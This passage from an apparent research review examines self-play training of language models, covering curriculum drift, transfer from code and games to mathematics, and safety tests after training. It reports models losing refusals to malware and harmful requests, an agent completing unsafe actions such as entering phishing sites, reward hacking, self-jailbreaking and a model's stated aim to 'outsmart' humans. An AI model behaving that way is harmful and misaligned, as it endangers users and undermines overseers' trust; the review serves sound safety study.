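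The requests that Chu and colleagues print include a family holiday in Paris, a marketing plan for a coffee shop and a character sketch of an aristocratic spy. The designers want a general assistant, so hardly any task could count as outside its domain. The relevant drift would be a change in the mix of tasks, for example if mathematics grew from a sixth of the requests to half.

The proposer's reward could cause such a change. If r̄ is the average score, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives the solver's answers, and p is a penalty for similar wording, then a correctly formatted request earns:

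R = max(0, 1 − r̄ − p)

When the average score is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.1, the proposer's reward is 0.7. If the judge scores the solver's poems lower than its emails, the proposer gets a higher reward by asking for poems. The limit on mathematics appears only in the prompt, so exceeding it does not reduce the proposer's reward.

The proposer earns more for a request that the solver can never answer well than for one that it sometimes answers well, so this is not a learnability reward either. Chu and colleagues remove many of the impossible requests later, when they select tasks for the solver, by keeping those for which the judge's scores vary most between attempts. However, the proposer has already been rewarded by then, so it may keep learning to write impossible requests. As in R-Diverse, a penalty for moving away from the starting model should slow the drift.

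Using a judge also creates a risk that the solver may learn a style the judge overrates. Chu and colleagues tested their judge on pairs of answers in which the worse answer had the more elaborate style. The judge preferred the worse answer in about 15% of these pairs at the start and about 10% after ten rounds. A fixed judge would have kept its original bias, and the solver could have continued to exploit it.

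J-Zero's average scores rose for all ten rounds with the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while R-Zero's and G-Zero's peaked in the second. Chu et al. and Li et al. thus both found that R-Zero soon stops improving. Each team was promoting a competing system, but their agreement makes it less likely that the decline resulted only from one team's setup.

Chu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the tasks themselves. In each round, they had Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in training, compare the solver's answers with the proposer's own answers to the same requests. The solver's answers won 87.9% of the comparisons at first and about 66% later. They attribute the decline to harder requests, on which both models do badly, but vague or impossible requests would have the same effect.

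### A count of tasks by subject

The most direct way to test whether tasks leave the domain would be to sort them by subject at several points in training and compare the proportions. Zhao and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Chu and colleagues do not report such a count, and each of the measures they do report could change independently of the tasks' subject.

| System and length of training | Measure | Change during training | Effect of a new subject on the measure |
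|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, up to 500 steps | Complexity, edit distance and answer diversity | All rose | Small if the code has the same structure |
| R-Zero, five rounds | Share of questions that GPT-4o considers duplicates | Rose from 71% to 84% | None if the method is the same |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | Share of questions that GPT-4o considers duplicates | Fell from 59% to 53% | None if the method is the same |
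| R-Diverse, five rounds | Starting model's score on the questions | Fell from 47.5% to 39.0% | None if the difficulty is the same |
| J-Zero, ten rounds | How often the solver's answer beats the proposer's | Fell from 87.9% to about 66% | None if the gap in quality is the same |

Chu and colleagues came closest to counting the types of request. They instructed Claude to label each request as mathematics, code, explanation, advice, writing or other before choosing the better answer. Adding up these labels for each round would show whether the mix of requests changed, but they report only which answers Claude chose.

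Researchers could also do a count for Absolute Zero, which is the more important case because its designers meant it to train only on code. Zhao and colleagues announced that they were releasing their logs, code and models. With 64 proposals for each of three task types at every step, a run of 500 steps produces up to 96,000 proposals, but a researcher could read just a sample. If programs about medicine grew from 2% of the tasks to 10%, a random 200 from the beginning of the run and 200 from the end would probably be enough to show the increase.

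The labels would have to reflect variable names, comments and the messages in induction tasks, as well as the calculations. It would also help to separate programs that only mention a subject from those that require knowledge of it.

Training the solver also changes the shared weights, so an increase in medical tasks would not by itself show that the proposer's reward was responsible. Zhao and colleagues ran a version of Absolute Zero that could help separate these effects, in which they trained the model only as a solver but still prompted it for new tasks. Its average score across coding and mathematics was 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. If the tasks in that version changed subject as much as those in the full system, the proposer's reward could not be the main cause.

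## Tests of whether abilities spread beyond the training domain

Even a complete count of proposed tasks by subject would not show whether the solver's abilities had spread. The main evidence on this comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that training on Python puzzles improved mathematics scores by far more than the average of 0.65 points gained by models trained on human-curated coding problems. However, most of the six models in the comparison group started with much higher scores.

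### Where the comparison models started

All of these models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model from Alibaba. Four of the six comparison models started from an instruction-tuned version, which Alibaba had already trained to answer users' questions. The standard instruction-tuned version averaged 37.0 on the six sets of mathematics problems, about 10 points above the general base model.

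| Training | Starting model | Mathematics before | Mathematics after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | General base | 27.5 | 38.4 | +10.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Coding | 23.9 | 39.1 | +15.2 |
| AceCoder, learned reward | Coding | 23.9 | 27.5 | +3.6 |
| AceCoder, rule-based reward | Coding | 23.9 | 28.5 | +4.6 |
| AceCoder, learned reward | Instruction-tuned | 37.0 | 37.4 | +0.4 |
| AceCoder, rule-based reward | Instruction-tuned | 37.0 | 36.9 | −0.1 |
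| CodeR1, 2,000 problems | Instruction-tuned | 37.0 | 35.6 | −1.4 |
| CodeR1, 12,000 problems | Instruction-tuned | 37.0 | 33.5 | −3.5 |

The CodeR1 models came from a long-context variant of the instruction-tuned model, for which Zhao and colleagues give no mathematics score. Using 37.0 as their starting score too gives an average gain of about 0.6 for the six models, close to the published figure.

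The fairest comparison is between models that started from the same coding model. In that comparison, training on human-curated problems added about 4 points and Absolute Zero added 15.2, so Absolute Zero's lead is about 11 points instead of more than 14. That lead is still large, but self-play may not explain all of it. AceCoder trains models to write programs, whereas two of Absolute Zero's three task types require the solver to trace a program step by step, which is closer to working through a mathematics problem. Zhao and colleagues also trained for more steps than is usual for such models. Isolating the effect of self-play would require training a model for equally long on the same three task types, using programs written by people.

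Another doubt is whether Absolute Zero's models learned any mathematics. Their final scores were 38.4 and 39.1, only slightly above the instruction-tuned model's 37.0. A base model may know how to solve a problem but answer without working it out, or fail to state its final answer clearly. Training on almost any task with checked answers could correct these habits and raise the mathematics score without teaching the model any mathematics. Instruction tuning already corrects much of this, so an instruction-tuned model has less to gain.

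The instruction-tuned score is only a rough guide to what the base model already knew, because Alibaba's instruction tuning used about a million example answers and may have taught the model some mathematics. For comparison, SimpleRL-Zoo trained the same general base model on 8,500 human-curated mathematics problems and reached 38.5, almost the same score as Absolute Zero reached with Python puzzles. Either the puzzles taught mathematics about as well as mathematics problems did, or both kinds of training mainly brought out the same ability the model already had.

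Some of the test sets are also small. The 2024 and 2025 sets from AIME, an American mathematics competition, have only 30 problems each, but each set counts as much in the average as a set of 500. The coding model solved six more AIME problems after training, which accounts for about 3.3 points of its 15.2-point gain in the average.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the general base model on fewer types of task. When trained only to predict outputs, it scored 32.0 in mathematics, a gain of 4.5 points compared with 10.9 for the full set of tasks. Narrower training therefore reduced the spread to mathematics but did not stop it. The version trained only as a solver scored 36.0, so most of the gain did not depend on training the proposer.

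### Model family and size

The gain was much smaller for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose mathematics score rose from 3.4 to 6.8. Training on human-curated mathematics problems raised the same model's score only to 7.2. Zhao and colleagues conclude that gains depend on the strength of the starting model. This fits the view that training brings out existing ability, since Llama had less ability to bring out, but a weaker model might also learn more slowly.

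Among the Qwen coding models, the gain in mathematics grew with size:

| Parameters | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.8 | 26.5 | +7.7 |
| 7 billion | 23.9 | 39.1 | +15.2 |
| 14 billion | 20.2 | 43.0 | +22.8 |

The largest model's gain looks bigger partly because it started with a lower score than the model half its size. This was probably because it was worse at giving answers in the form the test required, not because it knew less mathematics. The final scores are a better guide, and the largest model's was only 3.9 points higher than that of the model half its size. For a general model with 14 billion parameters, the six scores that Zhao and colleagues list imply a gain of about 13 points, not much more than the 10.9 for the smaller general model.

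Both general models improved at mathematics, which they had not practised, but not at every kind of programming. On HumanEval+, a test of writing short programs, the score fell from 73.2 to 71.3 for the smaller model and from 78.0 to 70.7 for the larger one.

### One attempt and many attempts

To find out whether self-play had given models new reasoning ability, Chae and colleagues let them try each problem many times. They studied Absolute Zero with the Qwen2.5 coding models of three and seven billion parameters. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem:

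pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, and the starting model solves each in 2% of its attempts. It scores 2% with one attempt per problem and about 87% with a hundred. Training then raises its success rate to 40% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The score with one attempt rises to 20% because the model solves the first problem more reliably, but the score with a hundred attempts falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the second.

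Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on two coding tests and on AIME problems. Self-play models beat their starting models when allowed few attempts but fell behind when allowed many. They conclude that the starting model still limits the self-play model's reasoning, which fits their theoretical argument that training only changes how likely the model is to give answers it could already give.

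However, the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant, so the results don't establish that self-play made any problems unsolvable, though they also give no sign that it made new ones solvable. Chae and colleagues think self-play preserves the starting model's range better than ordinary reinforcement learning does, perhaps because self-play's training tasks are more varied.

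### How self-play changed the models

Their second question was how the difficulty of the proposed tasks changed during training. They took 800 output-prediction tasks from different points in training and had both the starting model and the trained model attempt each one eight times. Later tasks had lower success rates. Success rates are more direct evidence of difficulty than the complexity scores in Absolute Zero's logs, because a complicated program can still be easy to follow. The trained model also wrote longer answers to harder tasks, while the starting model adjusted its answer length much less.

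The third question concerned entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours a few. For a set of tasks D, Chae and colleagues average over the tokens in the model's answers:

H = −E[ log π(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎, x) ]

Entropy here measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, given the task and the answer so far. It fell during self-play, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the model explored fewer alternatives as training went on. This makes it harder to keep a curriculum open-ended. Entropy stayed higher when the model was proposing tasks than when it was solving them. In the smaller model, it fell less when Chae and colleagues stopped training the proposer.

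They then counted how many weights changed. If n is the total number of weights, their measure of sparsity is:

S = 1 − (number of changed weights) / n

Self-play left about 45.7% of the weights in the seven-billion-parameter model unchanged. It changed a larger share than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but a smaller share than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The comparison used published models with different training data and amounts of training, so self-play may not explain the difference. The count also cannot show whether the changed weights affect coding, mathematics or something else. Chae and colleagues leave open whether self-play makes a model more likely to forget other skills.

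In their last experiment, the variant reward that peaks at a 50% success rate lowered final accuracy by 2% and barely affected entropy. They tested one self-play method in two fairly small models, and they caution that other methods or larger models may behave differently.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

The same dispute exists in research on reinforcement learning with human-curated problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with trained versions on several mathematics tests. The trained models did better when both had only a few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. Several of these researchers also worked on Absolute Zero.

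An objection is that a model can get the right answer by bad reasoning or luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The paper argues that training does promote correct reasoning, and that the usual measure hides this.

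*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can create new abilities by combining simpler ones. If a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it will complete all twenty about four times in 100,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the whole problem more than a third of the time. Training would then have made the complete solution achievable in practice, even though the model could already do every step.

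In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the content of answers from a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and from a version they had trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems, training raised the share of correct answers on one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then had the base model write answers and, at each position, compared its most likely token with the trained model's. If the two matched, the base model continued by itself. If they differed, the trained model's token went into the answer. This happened for about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

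The trained model usually began with "Alright". Making the base model begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2%, accounting for about a third of the gain from training. The trained model's later word choices contributed more, and inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce their effect.

The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but often chose wrongly at a few important points. Whether choosing correctly at those points is a new ability depends partly on how one defines a new ability. The small share of tokens borrowed from the trained model also understates their influence, because each one affects everything the base model writes afterwards. With the trained model's help, the base model's answers became nearly twice as long.

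If one opening word can produce a third of a gain in mathematics, some of Absolute Zero's gain may come from similar changes in how the model approaches a problem. Running the same experiment on Absolute Zero's models would show how much of the gain does.

Under both explanations, practice on code can make a model noticeably better at mathematics, even if the developer wants a specialist. If training mostly brings out existing abilities, the developer can foresee much of what could emerge by giving the starting model many attempts at problems in other fields. That test could miss the most important changes if training instead combines simple skills into new ones.

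### Transfer from simple games

Games allow a clearer test of transfer, because their rules have little to do with most school subjects. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card game. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of difficult science questions and a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

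Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average score of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 34.0 to 43.4, and training on all three games raised it to 44.5. Although the training tasks were very narrow, scores improved in every subject tested. For the science and general tests, Liu and colleagues gave the base model worked examples in the prompt, so those two comparisons may not be exact.

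The researchers also used another language model to look for shared reasoning methods in games and mathematics. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions. Expected-value calculation, which is central to poker, appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results make some transfer of method plausible, but they do not prove that the games taught the model those methods.

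Models with more previous training gained much less. An instruction-tuned Llama model improved by 2.0 points, and a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's answers improved by 1.4. As with the comparison models for Absolute Zero, much of the benefit seems to come from fixing weaknesses that other training also fixes.

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a Qwen3 model that could already reason well and trained it on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. When the model worked alone, its average on mathematics and science questions rose from 60.7 to 62.8, but its score on the hardest science questions fell from 39.4 to 34.9. It gained 3.5 points when copies debated each other, and 3.0 when they worked together in AutoGen, a system for cooperating agents. In the debates, the trained agents ignored each other or drifted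 from the question less often. This is some evidence that training on games can improve how agents work together, although the increases are small.

The choice of opponent greatly affected how specialised the models became. A model that learned Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent scored zero in all five other games, including a larger version of poker. A model that learned it through self-play could play all five to some degree. Yuan and colleagues regard the fixed-opponent result as a failure to generalise, but a developer of specialists might prefer it. However, a model that cannot play other games may still have dangerous abilities that those games do not test.

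*Stratagem* (2026) also reports gains in mathematics, coding and general reasoning from self-play in games. Training on several games gave the best result on six of nine tests.

### Persuasion, tool use and planning

Improvement at mathematics is weak evidence that a system is becoming a general agent. Mathematics and coding both reward careful work on problems with definite answers, whereas the concerns about general agents involve influencing people, using tools and carrying out long plans.

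The closest measure of persuasion comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested their models on Truth and Deception, a conversation game absent from their training. One player tries to mislead the other about which of two statements is true. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 49.6% of games, and the model trained only on tic-tac-toe won 79.9%. Self-play probably taught the model to follow the rules of games in general, which the base model was bad at, rather than to deceive. An instruction-tuned model won 75.5% without any training on the three games used for self-play. It also won 97.6% of games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, while the base model won 0.2%. The published win rates also do not separate success at deceiving from success at detecting deception.

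Self-written tasks can teach tool use when the tasks involve tools. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025), an instruction-tuned Llama model explored a set of tools, wrote tasks for itself and practised them. Each task came with a program to check the result, an example solution and examples of failure. The model's performance on two tests of tool use more than doubled. This improvement was within the training domain, so it gives little evidence about whether a model that practises only Python puzzles would become better at using tools.

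We found no test of tool use or long-term planning after self-play on such puzzles, although one may exist. Zhao and colleagues tested only coding and mathematics, and they list more complex agentic tasks as future work. Researchers could test this by giving the same tools and tasks to a model before and after self-play, and to its instruction-tuned version. Without the instruction-tuned version, they could mistake learning to follow the required format for learning to act as an agent.

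## Safety tests before and after self-play training

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the safety of models before and after they trained on tasks that a model had generated. Such tests are needed because a model could get better at mathematics and also become more willing to write a virus. The paper uses the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that appear while an AI agent improves itself.

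In most of the tests, the trained models were more likely to carry out harmful requests. It is much less clear that the origin of the tasks caused this.

### Absolute Zero models and harmful requests

Shao and colleagues took four models that Zhao and colleagues had trained with Absolute Zero and compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They used four collections of harmful requests:

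- HarmBench has 400 requests, which they gave to the models directly, without any of the tricks people use to get round refusals. A classifier labelled each response safe or unsafe.
- HEx-PHI has 300 requests in ten prohibited categories. GPT-4.1 scored each response from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe), and any score below 5 counted as safe.
- SALAD-Bench has about 21,300 requests, and a judge model trained for the purpose labelled the responses.
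- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and ransomware. GPT-4o judged the responses, and only clear refusals counted. Shao and colleagues gave this test only to the coding models.

The table gives the percentage of safe responses before and after training, or of refusals in the case of RedCode-Gen.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
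| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion parameters | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion parameters | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14 billion parameters | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen scores fell. Chance could explain the smallest change, since the smaller general model gave only eight fewer safe responses out of 300 on HEx-PHI. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, especially for falls of six to nine points on a test with more than 21,000 requests. Model size made no consistent difference.

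Refusals fell most on RedCode-Gen. The smaller coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards, and the larger model went from 52 refusals to eight. These requests are also the most similar to the training tasks, because they ask for a Python function. In Absolute Zero, the solver earns −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer in the wrong format, so a refusal would always earn a negative reward. The puzzles probably gave the model little reason to refuse, but they trained it to attempt every request for code.

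RedCode-Gen's refusal rate doesn't show whether the malicious code works, because irrelevant or broken code lowers the rate as much as working malware does.

The published models cover only the beginning and end of training, so Shao and colleagues trained the two seven-billion-parameter starting models for 200 steps with the official Absolute Zero code. They ran HarmBench every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards in both runs, and they conclude that safety declines gradually. This makes it less likely that the published models were less safe only because training happened to stop at a bad point. However, any cause that grows with the amount of training would produce a similar curve, whoever wrote the tasks.

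### Agents that practised on generated tasks

Shao and colleagues also tested two systems that learn to act. In one of them, AgentGen, a language model writes descriptions of many environments and then planning tasks for each one. It draws on texts from different fields to make the environments more varied. An agent then learns from worked examples of the tasks.

Shao and colleagues tested AgentGen, starting from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on Agent-SafetyBench, which has 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments. The agent's safety rate fell after training, although they plot this result and leave it out of their table of exact scores. This extends the earlier finding to a much larger model that had already learned to follow users' instructions. But AgentGen doesn't reward a proposer based on a solver's success rate, so it tests training on generated tasks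 more broadly.

SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. A separate curriculum generator sets harder tasks as SEAgent improves. Shao and colleagues compared SEAgent with its starting model, UI-TARS-7B-DPO, on 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety test for computer-use agents. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, and in others the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing website.

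GPT-4o judged whether the agent intended to do something unsafe, and a set of fixed rules checked whether it completed the unsafe action. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent completed the unsafe action.

| Scenario | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Web | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| Multimedia | 60.0 | 91.7 |
| Office software | 45.5 | 54.5 |
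| Code | 68.2 | 77.3 |
| Social media | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phishing email | 55.6 | 72.7 |
| reCAPTCHA | 44.4 | 12.5 |
| Accounts | 8.3 | 14.3 |
| Phishing website | 18.2 | 71.4 |
| All tasks | 39.5 | 55.3 |

Each scenario has an average of only 14 tasks, so the separate rows are rough estimates, and the overall rise is more reliable than any one of them. The percentages also suggest that the two agents were not scored on exactly the same tasks. For phishing websites, 18.2% fits two tasks out of 11, while 71.4% fits five out of seven or ten out of 14.

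Shao and colleagues describe an agent that became less likely to refuse harmful requests and less cautious after training. In their convincing example of a lost refusal, a user asks the agent to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video, with a caption meant to frighten people on social media. The starting model refused, but after training the agent opened an image editor, typed the caption and saved the file.

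The example of lost caution is weaker. The user asks the agent to put a question to a chatbot on a website, and the browser displays a "Not secure" warning because the site is a phishing page. In their main text, Shao and colleagues write that the starting model avoided clicking on such sites and that training destroyed this awareness of risk. In the record in their appendix, however, the starting model clicked on the text box, waited and then failed to complete the task. The trained agent continued and clicked a button that would have led to a malicious page. In this example, the starting model apparently avoided that page only because it wasn't capable enough to get that far.

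The same problem affects the completion rates. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 13.0% to 40.5% in a code editor and from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor. An agent that completes more tasks overall will also complete more harmful ones, even if it is no more willing to attempt them. GPT-4o's judgement of the agent's intention should depend less on the agent's skill, and Shao and colleagues report that unsafe intentions also became more common in most categories. Together with the lost refusal, this is reasonable evidence that the agent became more willing to attempt harmful tasks, though the completion rates alone would exaggerate the change.

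### Models with little safety training to lose

Skill may have affected the Absolute Zero results too. All four starting models were base or coding models without the instruction tuning that normally teaches a model to refuse. A base model can produce a "safe" response by rambling or failing to answer. Training on puzzles makes its answers more coherent, and some of those answers will then be harmful. On HEx-PHI, a response that breaks the rules but doesn't fully carry out the request scores 4 and counts as safe, so a model could get a worse safety result just by becoming more competent.

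This explanation fits the RedCode-Gen results less well, because the coding models each clearly refused about 50 requests before training and fewer than half as many afterwards. But the starting models already agreed to two-thirds of requests for malware, so they were not good examples of safe specialists.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with models that reliably refused harmful requests. These were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 with one to four billion parameters. Liu, Fu and Ho trained each model for 500 steps with Absolute Zero, and separately with EVOL-RL, which they describe as training on mathematics problems that the model generates. They tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests.

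Before training, the models refused 96% to 99% of the requests. Under both methods, the refusal rate fell by about 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and finished at around 70% to 75%. With EVOL-RL, for example, Qwen3 fell from 99.0% to 69.9%, Gemma from 98.7% to 75.4%, and Llama from 96.2% to 72.1%.

These results largely answer the objection about base models. A model that had learned to refuse almost all the harmful requests in the test ended up complying with more than a quarter of them. The models are still very small by current standards, so larger ones may not decline by the same amount. Liu and colleagues expect longer training to cause further decline, but they describe the curves as stabilising by the end, which gives little support for this.

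### Protecting the features behind refusals

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models could improve without losing their refusals. They used a transcoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each feature, they calculated how strongly it contributed to a refusal:

α = f · ∂ log π(refusal | x) / ∂f

Here f is the feature's activity, x is a harmful request and π is the probability the model assigns to refusing it. The derivative measures how much a small increase in the feature's activity would raise the log of that probability. Liu and colleagues ran this calculation on 1,429 prompts from three collections and kept the features that mattered in all three, less than 2% of the total.

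As a check, they switched these features off in the Llama model, and its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Altering the same number of randomly chosen features changed the rate by at most about eight percentage points in either direction. The selected features therefore contribute a lot to refusals, although the model still refused nearly half of the requests without them.

During self-play, Liu and colleagues penalised the models for changing the activity of these features. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and reasoning improved about as much as it did without the penalty. The decline in refusals therefore looks more like a side effect of training that does nothing to protect them than a requirement for better reasoning.

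A stronger penalty also made the models refuse more harmless requests, and Liu and colleagues report only that they kept the rate of such refusals below 18%. They give the strength of the penalty inconsistently, as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another.

Shao and colleagues instead tried to repair a model after training. They took the smaller general Absolute Zero model and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of responses, with the safer response in each pair labelled. Its score on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play. That restored 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. Neither method restricts the tasks the model practises on.

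### A missing comparison

To show that self-proposed tasks caused the decline, researchers would need to compare the model with a second one trained for equally long on tasks written by people. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this comparison. The decline could result from reinforcement learning, practice on code or almost any further training.

There is good reason to suspect the last of these. Shao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. On this view, safety training has a shallow effect that later training for another purpose easily overwrites.

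Shao and colleagues ran two further checks on the seven-billion-parameter coding model. They first examined the problems and solutions from self-play and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content. This counts against the forum conjecture that the proposer learns to write tasks the solver objects to, at least in this run. It also means the model's behavior could change while its tasks stayed within the domain. However, they do not report how many tasks fell under each subject, so they could have missed a small amount of drift.

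In the second check, Shao and colleagues collected every problem the solver had answered correctly and trained the starting model to imitate the solutions. This supervised fine-tuning lowered its HarmBench score from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas self-play lowered it to 63.5%. They infer that the pressure to perform the task may be a root cause of the decline. The experiment shows that the training method matters, but because both versions used self-proposed problems, it can't show whether problems written by people would have lowered the score less.

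Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, came closest to making the missing comparison. They tested models that they and other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on human-curated problems in mathematics or coding. Some started from instruction-tuned models. Another, from SimpleRL-Zoo, started from the same general seven-billion-parameter model as one of the Absolute Zero models. The safety tests contained 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections, and two automatic judges rated the responses. Cho and colleagues conclude that this training maintained or improved safety while improving the models' reasoning.

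If the same were true under Shao and colleagues' conditions, something about Absolute Zero would have to explain its decline. The two studies differ too much to settle this. Cho and colleagues used different requests and a deliberately minimal prompt, and many of their models practised mathematics rather than code. They also stopped their own training runs early, which limits how much training can change a model.

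### A penalty that Absolute Zero leaves out

Cho and colleagues offer a theory of why safety might survive. They assume that a model has a limited number of ways to answer a request x, which they call token paths. Each path r has a fixed chance of success, g(r), and a fixed chance of being safe, s(r). Training rewards success but penalises the model for moving away from its starting version, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Under these conditions, the best policy makes successful paths more common, by the same kind of reweighting that Chae and colleagues describe:

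p\*(r | x) = p\_ref(r | x) · w(r) / Z(x), where w(r) = exp( g(r) / β )

The starting model takes path r with probability p\_ref, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Cho and colleagues show that the average safety of the answers can change by no more than:

| Cov(s, w) | / E[ w ]

The covariance measures whether successful paths also tend to be safer or less safe. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

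Suppose a model answers a request bluntly half the time and cautiously the other half. Blunt answers always earn the reward but are safe only half the time, while cautious answers never earn it but are always safe. Before training, 75% of answers are safe. After training with β at 1, 73% of answers are blunt and the safe share falls to about 63%. With β at 0.1, the penalty is much weaker, so nearly every answer is blunt and only about half are safe. If blunt and cautious answers had been equally safe, the shift towards blunt answers would not have changed the safe share.

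Absolute Zero has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the conditions of this theory don't hold for it. The missing penalty alone could explain why its models became less safe while those tested by Cho and colleagues did not, in which case the proposer would have little to do with the decline.

The theory also doesn't cover the case these experiments test. It describes how rewards for answering a request change the answers to that same request, but here the model is rewarded for solving puzzles and its safety is tested with requests for malware. Cho and colleagues suggest that safety and success will be independent if the reward is zero outside the training tasks. But the model uses the same weights for both kinds of answer, so practice on puzzles may still change its response to a malware request.

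Researchers could test this directly by training the instruction-tuned models that Liu and colleagues used, some with Absolute Zero and others on programs written by people, with the same three types of task and the same number of steps. Training both groups with and without the penalty would show how much of the decline comes from omitting it. Testing the safety of the version that Zhao and colleagues trained only as a solver would help show whether rewarding the proposer makes a difference.

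### From insecure code to hostile answers

All of these tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model might also become hostile without such a request. The best-known evidence that narrow training can cause this is Betley and colleagues' 2025 work on emergent misalignment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises and extends.

Betley and colleagues took models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned them on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, and they also began to give toxic and otherwise troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters, which belongs to the same family as two of the Absolute Zero starting models.

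The broad change did not appear when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or when they presented the insecure code as educational. Coding practice was therefore not enough to cause it. The educational version contained the same kind of flaw, so what the insecure answers implied about the assistant's purpose seems to have mattered.

This experiment shows that training within one field can change behavior far outside it. However, people chose the insecure examples and the models learned by imitating them, whereas Absolute Zero's proposer chooses its own tasks and its solver learns from rewards. What Shao and colleagues found in the self-play data is also closer to the harmless control than to the insecure examples. Ordinary puzzles should not make a model hostile through the effect seen in this experiment, although other kinds of training on them may still weaken its refusals.

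A self-proposed curriculum could still come to resemble the insecure data. In induction tasks, Python checks only whether the solver's program returns the right values, so a program with a security flaw can earn the full reward. Shao and colleagues looked for explicitly harmful content but do not mention looking for insecure code. Most of the short puzzles that Zhao and colleagues print only rearrange or add up numbers, so they offer little opportunity for a security flaw.

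Reward hacking, in which a model exploits a fault in the verifier instead of doing the task, is another way coding practice might lead to worse conduct. Anthropic's November 2025 study of reward hacking in coding environments concerns how a model obtains its reward, not who proposes the tasks. Zhao and colleagues chose to check answers by running code partly because a learned judge is easier to exploit. To connect reward hacking with self-proposal, researchers would have to find out whether a proposer exposes more faults in the verifier than a fixed list of problems does, and whether the solver behaves worse after exploiting them.

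*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how models trained on harmless mathematics or code can reason their way out of refusing harmful requests, even when no user has tried to trick them. In the paper's test, models receive 313 harmful requests, and GPT-5 looks for unsafe answers in which at least one sentence of the preceding reasoning gives the model a reason to comply. Running this test on Absolute Zero's models could show whether they still recognise a request as harmful but find a reason to go ahead, or no longer treat it as harmful.

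### The "uh-oh moment"

The passage that Zhao and colleagues called the "uh-oh moment" is closer to unprompted hostility than to a failure to refuse a harmful request. Their Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", and that this was "for the brains behind the future". Zhao and colleagues call for more work on the implications and on training that takes safety into account, but they do not claim that the model planned to harm anyone.

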